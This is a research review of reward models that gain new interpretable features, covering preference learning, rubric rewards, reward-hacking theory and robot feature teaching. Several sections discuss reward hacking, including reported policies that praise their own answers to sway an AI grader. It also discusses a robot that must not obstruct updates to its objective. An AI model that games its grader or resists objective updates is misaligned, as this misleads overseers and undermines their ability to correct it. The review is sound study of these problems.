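# Reward models that gain new human-interpretable features over time

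## Reward features, and what happens when some are left out

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour so that training can favour high-scoring behaviour. Developers use reward models when they cannot write a simple test for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a robot that carries a cup the way its owner likes. The most common kind is a neural network that outputs a single number. Another kind computes the score from named features, which are measurable properties that a person can understand, such as factual correctness or distance from a laptop. The features that a reward model can score at a given time form its vocabulary. Nobody can list every relevant property in advance, so researchers have looked for ways to start with a short vocabulary and extend it as people notice concerns it does not cover.

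### Learning a score from comparisons

People are unreliable when they have to put a number on how much they like something, and comparing two things is easier. The usual training data therefore consists of preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

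$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of two gives it about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, in which developers take a language model, attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, and adjust the network to minimise $-\log P$ for the choices people made. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

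The reward model then stands in for the person. The policy, which is the language model or robot controller in training, produces responses; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

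where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty slows the policy down. It does nothing to correct the score.

### One number, or a sum of features

A reward model of this kind is monolithic: a single network outputs one score, and whatever properties it responds to stay hidden in its weights. A modular reward computes separately defined features and then combines them by a stated rule, most simply a weighted sum:

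$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one feature and each $w_i$ is its weight.

Roboticists used reward features for years before language models made reward models famous. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) illustrates the trade-off with a robot that carries a cup past a laptop. Its owner demonstrates the task once, keeping the cup well clear of the laptop in case it spills. A network that learns from raw positions and joint angles could explain that demonstration in many ways. For example, the owner might want the cup upright or just like curved paths. Ruling out these alternatives takes a lot of varied data, but a robot that already has "distance from laptop" as a feature can work out the preference almost immediately.

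The drawback is that someone has to choose the features. Bobu and colleagues point out that this choice limits which rewards the robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a deep network combines the features. If no feature carries information about the laptop, neither method can learn a reward that depends on the laptop.

For language models, the modular reward usually takes the form of a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. A second language model, the grader, reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the score as the weighted share of criteria met:

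$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $c_j$ equal to 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Rubrics are often specific to one prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition; it has ten items, from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to a consistent style.

To show the arithmetic with a much smaller rubric, suppose a factual question has two criteria, "correct" with weight 6 and "concise" with weight 3.

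| Response | Correct (6) | Concise (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but long | 6 | 0 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| B: concise but wrong | 0 | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

Training on this rubric favours A. Anyone who objects to the ranking can see which weight produced it and change that weight. A monolithic model could easily rank the two responses the same way, but it would give the objector only two scores, without showing what produced them.

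Many real rubrics include faults as well as merits, and the formulas treat faults differently. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts points when a fault is present, while *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) awards points for avoiding it, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Some developers also don't add up separate scores for the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, which trained better policies than their fixed weights did. But this loses much of a rubric's value for oversight, because people can still read the criteria but not the rule that combines them, which is back inside a network.

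### Why the list is always incomplete

Some omissions are oversights. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so a response that mentions this and then digresses into the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid gets the same full marks as one that stays on the subject. Their human-written rubrics were still fairly thorough, averaging about 10 criteria per prompt for everyday questions and 18 for expert ones.

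Other omissions are hard to foresee because the behaviour appears only once training is under way. Rezaei and colleagues cite policies that learned to praise their own answers, writing lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which persuaded the grader that the advice was relevant. General-purpose criteria do not make up for such omissions. Gunjal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did worse when trained with one generic list of criteria for every prompt than with prompt-specific rubrics. They attributed this to requirements and common errors that the generic list missed.

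The problem probably gets worse for AI systems that use tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that each tool adds at least one property to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs adds another, such as whether the output of one tool suits the input of the next. Twenty tools make 190 pairs. Under these assumptions, unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the square of the number of tools, the fraction of relevant properties measured shrinks towards zero. The size of the fixed share in practice is an empirical question, and the number of properties to check depends heavily on it.

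### When an omission does harm

An incomplete reward is a problem because training optimises it. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward while moving away from what its designers meant the reward to capture. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable with respect to the true reward if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

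By this test some omissions look safe. If the true weights are 6 for "correct" and 3 for "concise", a reward without "concise" cannot separate a short correct answer from a long one, but it never ranks a worse response above a better one. A reward without "correct" ranks B above A. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Leaving one room out of the reward is harmless, but if the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Their rule of thumb is that an omission is tolerable as long as all the omitted features combined matter less than any single feature that remains.

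This no longer holds once policies behave probabilistically, as language models do. A policy that is correct 60% of the time and never concise averages 3.6 points on the "correct" criterion alone, while one that is correct half the time and always concise averages 3.0. On the full rubric, the first still averages 3.6 but the second averages 6.0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Their definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, whether or not training would make that change.

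*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective leaves out some of what a person cares about. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only $J < L$ of these attributes, and the robot pursues that objective as far as it can.

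The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute and score higher. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's true utility can end up below any given level, whichever attributes they chose to list. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns will usually ensure, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum.

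Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The starting values below are illustrative, and no value can fall below zero.

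| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The initial rise makes the failure easy to miss.

How far this applies to real training depends on how much attributes compete. Correctness and concision do compete to some extent, but many good qualities occur together or take little effort. Wang and Huang, building on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on employees with several tasks, use a milder model in which the policy gives some weight to unmeasured qualities, so it puts too little effort into them rather than none. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the reward covers one, the policy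 gives equal weight to the reward and the true goal, and each quality's value grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Effort then splits 80 to 20 instead of evenly, which loses only about 5% of the total value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually fix it by modifying the objective. They worry about very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective over outcomes. Under their conditions, making such an objective safe would take a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Their argument relies on the objective being fixed, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

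### Why updating the objective helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. The person should list whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource spent. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity falls as its value rises. The person should list revenue and engagement at the start, when both are at 3. Once those two pass 5, diversity and well-being have higher sensitivity, so the person should list them instead.

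They prove that true utility rises at every step if the person keeps choosing this way and the robot meets some conditions. The robot must be efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an unlisted attribute without gaining on a listed one. Without efficiency, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching the robot off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to the time between updates, and it must not obstruct those updates.

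This is good support for revising a reward but weaker support for adding new features to it. The list of attributes in the model never gets longer; attributes only enter and leave the objective as circumstances change. The person also has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those the objective leaves out.

Rezaei and colleagues offer a result that is about growth. They developed OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria to a rubric during training, and their Proposition 1 is its formal motivation. Reinforcement learning updates a policy along a gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters raise the expected reward. Let $g_U$ be the gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric as it stands. Then

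$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to its parameters. The last factor is the sum of the missing criteria's absolute weights. The proof uses the fact that each grade is 0 or 1, so the rubric's score for a response can be off by at most this sum. In the two-criterion example, the sum is 3 for a rubric without "concise" and 6 for one without "correct".

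The proposition makes the strong assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric already has the right weights and grades for the criteria it lists. In practice, grades are noisy. When Rezaei and colleagues compared several graders with human judgements, the graders averaged 0.81 on everyday prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The proposition also uses plain sums, whereas the training reward is the sum divided by the total positive weight, which changes whenever someone adds a criterion with positive weight.

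Lowering the bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. Suppose a rubric lacks both "gives detail" at +3 and "runs long" at −3, and a policy's responses always have both properties or neither. The two omissions cancel and the gradient is exactly right. Adding only the first criterion halves the bound, from 6 to 3, but makes the gradient worse. Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as a step towards tightening the bound, not as a full recovery of the true criteria.

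The proposition also does not cover a new criterion that is wrong. By the same argument, a criterion that people do not care about increases the possible error by its own weight. The limewater example shows how easily such a criterion could be added. Rezaei and colleagues treat the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable extra that the original rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the remark would train a policy to state something false.

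## Noticing that a concern is missing

A person or a program has to notice that a feature is missing before anyone can add it to a reward. The evidence is usually indirect, and the same evidence can appear when nothing is missing. For example, someone might push a robot in a way that its known features can't explain, reject a response that meets every written criterion, or make choices that the features don't predict.

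### Corrections that the known features cannot explain

Robots that learn from physical corrections usually treat each one as evidence about how much weight to give the features they already know. If someone pushes the arm down, the robot gives more weight to staying close to the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that this goes wrong when the person cares about a feature the robot doesn't have. The robot can only interpret the push through features it knows, so it may change a weight that was already right. To address this, they estimate how well the known features explain each correction.

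The estimate uses a common model of human choice, in which people usually pick actions that cost little by their own standards:

$$P(u) \propto e^{-\beta\, C(u)}$$

Here $u$ is the push and $C(u)$ is its cost, which combines the features of the resulting motion with the effort of pushing. If $\beta$ is zero, people push at random, and as $\beta$ grows, their pushes get closer to the best possible one. Roboticists normally fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues re-estimate it for each correction and treat it as the robot's confidence that its features explain what the person did.

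The robot measures the push, works out how it would bend the rest of the planned path, and computes the features of the new path. It then searches for $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much the robot assumes people mind effort. Someone who cares only about the known features has no reason to push harder than $u^*$. A large gap therefore suggests that some of the effort was meant for something else.

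For example, suppose a push has only a downward and a sideways part, so $k = 2$, and let $\lambda = 1$. The robot's only feature is height above the table, which the sideways part does not affect.

| What the person is doing | Down | Sideways | $\lVert u\rVert^2$ | $\lVert u^*\rVert^2$ | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the cup carefully | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Moving the cup away from a laptop | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
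| Lowering the cup clumsily | 3 | 2 | 13 | 9 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 1, the robot would learn from the first push and treat the other two as unexplained.

In the 2020 work, the robot mostly ignored corrections that its features could not explain. Twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Estimating confidence significantly reduced the robot's errors when the feature was missing and made no significant difference when it was present. But without the feature, the robot still could not learn what the person wanted. In Bobu and colleagues' 2022 system, when the confidence estimate $\hat\beta$ falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature by guiding the arm through examples. It adds the feature with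 a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight. This assumes that a person who has just intervened knows what they were trying to fix.

### Telling a missing feature from a clumsy push

The third row of the table is a false alarm, because the formula measures wasted effort and a slip of the hand also wastes effort. The formula is also sensitive to the strength of a push. Doubling both parts of the careful push leaves its direction unchanged but cuts $\hat\beta$ from 4 to 1.

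Bobu and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating the estimate on corrections whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 other people to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They then computed $\hat\beta$ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's feature set. The estimated confidence was significantly higher when the feature was included. Estimates without the feature clustered near zero, while those with it varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

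With these two distributions, the robot can use Bayes' rule to turn a new $\hat\beta$ into a probability that a feature is missing, which also depends on how common missing features are. Suppose values around 0.25 are six times as likely when a feature is missing as when it is present. If both cases are equally common, as assumed initially in the 2020 work, the probability of a missing feature is 86%. If only one correction in ten concerns a missing feature, the probability is 40%, and clumsiness is the more likely explanation. A robot with a fairly complete vocabulary could therefore ask for many features it does not need, unless whoever sets the threshold accounts for how rarely features are missing.

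More data can help, because random errors vary in direction, while an unrecognised concern shifts people's input consistently in the same direction. Bobu and colleagues also found that a single example could mislead the robot in other ways. They asked 12 people to demonstrate a whole task by guiding the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature. From one starting position, the demonstrations correctly left the robot with low confidence. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became highly confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, although the laptop remained the leading explanation.

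The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table, for which the robot did have a feature. That feature summed the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal motion was to drop to the table at once and then move along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot's features seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly, although all 12 together were enough to identify the right feature. Bobu and colleagues treat the gradual motion as noisy and suboptimal. It could equally mean that most people shared an idea of "close to the table" that the feature's formula did not match, in which case the robot needs a better definition of that feature rather than a new one.

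They also acknowledge that the method cannot tell an incomplete vocabulary from a wrong model of how people choose their actions, and that a richer vocabulary makes gaps harder to detect, because some combination of features will fit almost any single example.

### Standards that change as people look

With language models, people can say what they object to, but they may sense a problem before they can name it. For example, testers felt that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was "slightly off". In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied how people arrive at explicit criteria. They built a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria for a prompt, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried it, starting with a prompt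 for extracting named entities from 100 tweets.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One participant twice reported marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, which makes labels look reliable even though they don't reflect what the person thinks.

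Only the added criteria show that something was missing from the vocabulary, since relaxing the proper-noun rule changes the definition of an existing feature. Such redefinition seems to be common. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 15 practitioners over 131 evaluations. When they assessed outputs one at a time, their most frequent revision was to make a definition more specific (37%). One person who had asked generally for an inclusive email added a requirement for words such as "holiday" and "festive". The next most frequent revision was to switch to a different grader model (18%), which suggests that people sometimes blamed the grader. The study is a poor guide to how often people want to add criteria, because it asked them to develop a single criterion for each of these tasks.

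A new criterion may also be a reaction to the particular outputs a person has seen. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used nutrition or tutoring services. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, then read three outputs per prompt and revised or added to the criteria. Five language models did the same.

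Some additions addressed real faults in the outputs. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion ruling them out. Other additions seem to have been prompted more by what the outputs happened to contain. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but after seeing the outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. The language models mostly turned what was already in the outputs into requirements. One added that a response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted responses to avoid.

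Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. They leave the question open, and their design could not have settled it because everyone in a given field saw the same outputs and the instructions invited changes. A better test would show different outputs to different groups, then check whether people still endorsed their new criteria when judging fresh examples.

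People's scores can also change without any change in their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every participant rated seven ideas for overall quality and on eight named dimensions, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings across both rounds. One of the seven ideas was the same in both rounds.

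The repeated idea's average score for overall quality rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Test–retest reliability was only 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between rounds. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points for the researchers to be 95% confident that the change was more than noise. They found no significant change in the weights that people implicitly gave the eight dimensions.

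Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that judgements are noisy than that they drift in a particular direction. Somebody who rates an idea 5 one month and 8 the next may not have acquired a new concern. The participants also could not add a ninth dimension, so the study cannot show whether their vocabulary grew.

Zhang and colleagues also used the first-round ratings to tune an AI system that selected ideas for the second round. The AI-generated ideas then scored 0.29 points higher than before. The researchers concluded that this gain disappeared after they subtracted each person's change in score for the repeated idea. The corrected difference was −0.16 points, but its confidence interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.

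### Choices that the features do not predict

Developers can also look for missing features statistically, by training two models to predict the same human judgements. One is given only the named features, and the other is a black box that is given the whole response. If the black box does better on judgements held out from training, it must be using information that the first model lacks or cannot use. Researchers have measured this gap between black-box models and models that use small sets of features extracted from preference data.

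The black box is a fairer standard than perfect prediction because people rate inconsistently. A reliability of 0.586 means that roughly 41% of the variation in scores for the repeated idea was not reproducible. A feature-based model that explained 55% of the variation would therefore be close to the ceiling of about 59%, and any features added to explain the rest would mostly fit noise. The same ceiling applies to the black box, so comparing the two models gives a better idea of how much the features still miss.

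Even a real gap may not be caused by a missing feature. Suppose someone scores a correct answer 6 and a correct, concise one 9, but does not care whether a wrong answer is concise. The last column shows the closest fit possible with a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant.

| Response | Person's score | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correct nor concise | 0 | −0.75 |
| Concise only | 0 | 0.75 |
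| Correct only | 6 | 6.75 |
| Correct and concise | 9 | 8.25 |

The weighted sum gets each of the four scores wrong by 0.75, whereas a black box could learn them all. The vocabulary already contains both relevant features, but the weighted sum lacks an interaction between them, a rule that gives 3 extra points when a response has both properties. Zhang and colleagues list missing interactions as a limitation of their analysis, which modelled overall quality as a weighted sum of the eight dimensions.

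A third model can help separate these explanations. It should be as flexible as the black box but take only the named features as input. If it closes the gap, the developers need a better rule for combining the features they have. If it does not, a feature may be missing, or the grader may be measuring an existing one badly. For example, if the grader often misjudges correctness, a black box could recover some of the lost information from the text.

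A missing feature found this way does not automatically belong in the reward. People may consistently choose longer or more flattering responses without wanting a policy to learn those habits. The gap shows that something influences their choices, but someone still has to identify it and decide whether to reward it.

### Concerns on which the examples never differ

All of these methods can miss a concern if the behaviours that people compare never differ on it. With a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between two scores:

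$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i w_i\big(\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)\big)$$

If both responses in every pair have the same value for a feature, its term is always zero, whatever its weight. For example, if no response in the data reveals anyone's home address, a reward that ignores privacy will predict people's choices just as well as one that gives privacy a weight of 100. The black box will not reveal the gap either, because it learns from the same choices. Similarly, nobody will correct a robot for moving above a laptop if its path never goes near one.

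Two features that always vary together cause a similar problem. If every path that avoids the person also avoids the laptop, no number of demonstrations will show which of them matters. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for research on how robots can seek more diverse input from people.

Diverse examples at the start may still not be enough, because training can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before, as when policies learned to praise their own answers. People would have had little chance to object to that habit in preference pairs collected before it emerged. This is one reason to keep comparing new responses with older ones as training proceeds.

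People can also draw on knowledge from outside the examples. Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions, for instance about dietary history. Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting experts' criteria before particular outputs can narrow their attention and then, if resources allow, having the experts check real outputs for errors and omissions.

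## Teaching a robot a new feature

Once someone notices that a feature is missing, the robot needs a way to compute it. For example, "distance from laptop" needs a function that takes the positions of the arm and the laptop and returns a number. Early methods built such functions from simpler parts that engineers supplied. Later methods learn them from a person's movements or have a language model write them as code.

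### Building features from supplied parts

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues had robots add features to a map one at a time. The robot plans the best path under its current features and compares it with a path a person demonstrated. It then trains a small decision tree to distinguish places on its own path from places on the person's path, and uses the tree's output as a new feature of every place on the map. With this feature, the robot rates its mistaken path worse and the demonstrated path better, and it then repeats the process.

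In one test, the only inputs were a greyscale aerial photograph and blurred copies of it. No weighted sum of these produced a useful map, so without new features the planner chose nearly straight paths. The first feature that the method added was largely a road detector. It was lucky that people could interpret this feature, because nothing in the method selects for features they would recognise.

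Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) builds features for this that are easier to read. The features are logical conjunctions of simpler ones, such as being in the right-hand lane and driving fast.

Levine and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. A law-abiding expert drove at an average speed of 2.41 in the simulator's units. Levine and colleagues' method averaged 2.31, but Ratliff and colleagues' method averaged only 1.07, the same as a version that could not add features. Levine and colleagues explain that the decision trees in Ratliff and colleagues' method consider only two paths at a time, while their own method considers every state. When they started Ratliff and colleagues' method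 with just one relevant feature, which indicated the lowest speed, its average speed matched the expert's, but the car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

Both methods can only recombine the features engineers give them. For their off-road vehicle, Ratliff and colleagues supplied measurements such as slope, elevation and colour. If the highway simulator had lacked a feature for police cars, no conjunction could have included them.

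### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced FERL, a method that lets people teach a robot the missing feature directly. The robot described earlier, which asks for a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold, uses FERL. In 2022 they extended the method to rewards that a person teaches from scratch.

The person gives the robot feature traces, in which they guide the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the cup directly above it and move the cup away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from other heights and in other directions. They don't have to assign numbers to closeness, because the robot assumes only that the value falls along each trace.

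A small neural network, $\phi$, learns the feature from the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. Every pair of states in a trace becomes a training example, in which the earlier state $s$ should have a higher value than the later state $s'$. The ordering loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with feature values in place of reward scores:

$$L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \log \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

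This loss only compares states within the same trace. The network could satisfy it by giving one trace values from 5 down to 3 and another values from 2 down to 0. The comfortable end of the first trace would then count as closer to the laptop than the start of the second, which is directly above it. A second loss prevents this by treating all the starting points as equal to one another, and all the end points likewise:

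$$L_{\text{equiv}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

Here $P(s \succ s')$ is the fraction inside the logarithm of the ordering loss. The equivalence loss for a pair is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal. It rises to 1.63 if they differ by one and to 2.25 if they differ by two. The network minimises $L_{\text{ord}} + \lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the equivalence loss.

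A few traces produce many training pairs. The traces in Bobu and colleagues' experiments averaged 31 states, which makes $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ ordered pairs per trace, or 4,650 for ten traces. Ten traces also form 45 pairs of traces, and each adds two equivalence pairs, one of starting points and one of end points, for a total of 90. But these 4,740 training pairs come from only 310 states along ten lines through the workspace, so they contain much less information than 4,740 independent comparisons would. The person should therefore vary the direction and height.

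The assumption that all traces end at the same value also lets people teach lopsided features. For example, a teacher can get a robot to keep further from a person's front than from their sides by making the traces in front longer. But the robot will also treat careless stopping points as preferences. If a feature has no simple path from its highest value to its lowest, the teacher can label a trace as starting or ending partway along the scale.

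### Giving the new feature a weight

The robot rescales the finished feature so that its weight will be comparable with the others. The weight starts at zero, and the robot updates it from the push that it could not explain:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path the robot had planned, $\tau_H$ is the path after the push, $\Phi$ adds up the feature's value along a path, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The weight acts as a penalty in this formula. Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 on the planned path and 2 on the corrected one. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises from 0 to 2, so the robot plans a new path that stays farther from the laptop.

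The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which right after teaching is the new one. Bobu and colleagues chose this rule because earlier research had found that it is easier for people to correct one feature at a time. The older features don't change, because each has its own network.

One push gives only a rough idea of how much the laptop matters. The new weight depends on how far the person happened to move the arm and on the step size an engineer chose, so the robot may need further corrections to get the weight right.

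### How well people teach features

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL with an expert teacher and a real arm with seven joints. The six features included height above the table, keeping a cup upright, and closeness to a laptop that had moved since training. They compared each learned feature with the true formula at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The network learned the general shape of this feature but missed the finer structure.

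With FERL, engineers no longer had to write the feature, but they still had to choose suitable inputs. A full description of the arm and objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and with so little data the networks learned accidental correlations among them. Bobu and colleagues cut the inputs to 36 numbers, then trained each feature on either positions or orientations.

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to teach three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Each practised on another feature, saw the result, and then gave ten traces per feature. The features they taught had significantly lower errors than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from expert-taught ones (p = 0.096). With only 12 people, this does not show that novices teach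 as well as experts, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and they were told which features to teach, whereas someone who has just pushed a robot away from a laptop would have to work out alone which feature to teach.

People had some sense of whether their teaching had worked. Those who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people the learned feature, or behaviour it produces, and letting them reject it.

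### Traces compared with demonstrations

The main alternative to FERL is deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), which trains one network to fit demonstrations of the whole task. Bobu and colleagues compared the two when the robot had two features and lacked a third that mattered. The deep IRL network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one with every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations. FERL also did better with features that the novices had taught in simulation, even though deep IRL used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

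In a harder test, the robot started with no features. For a reward with three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, or about 1,120 states, while the alternative used up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,920 states. With expert teaching, FERL did better overall, although the alternative caught up on a reward that depended only on height above the table. When novices taught every feature, FERL had no significant advantage. Bobu and colleagues note that the novices had to use an awkward simulator. Still, the result suggests that errors can accumulate as a robot learns more features, since one rough feature among good ones did little harm, but FERL lost its advantage when several were rough.

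These comparisons favoured FERL in one respect. The true reward was always a weighted sum of features, a form that FERL assumes but the alternative had to learn. The results do not show how FERL would do if, for example, a person cared about the laptop only when the cup was full.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, guiding the arm away from one usually moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the objects instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves the laptop until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's motion has not changed, its speed and posture can't explain the edit.

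One study compared FERL's network with three new ones, using traces that the researchers had produced themselves. When a cup stood next to the laptop, no network learned from arm movements that the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. All of them learned to avoid the area where both objects had started. With traces that moved the laptop, one of the new networks learned a feature close to the correct one. The other two new networks also made use of these traces but learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL's network could not link the feature to the laptop.

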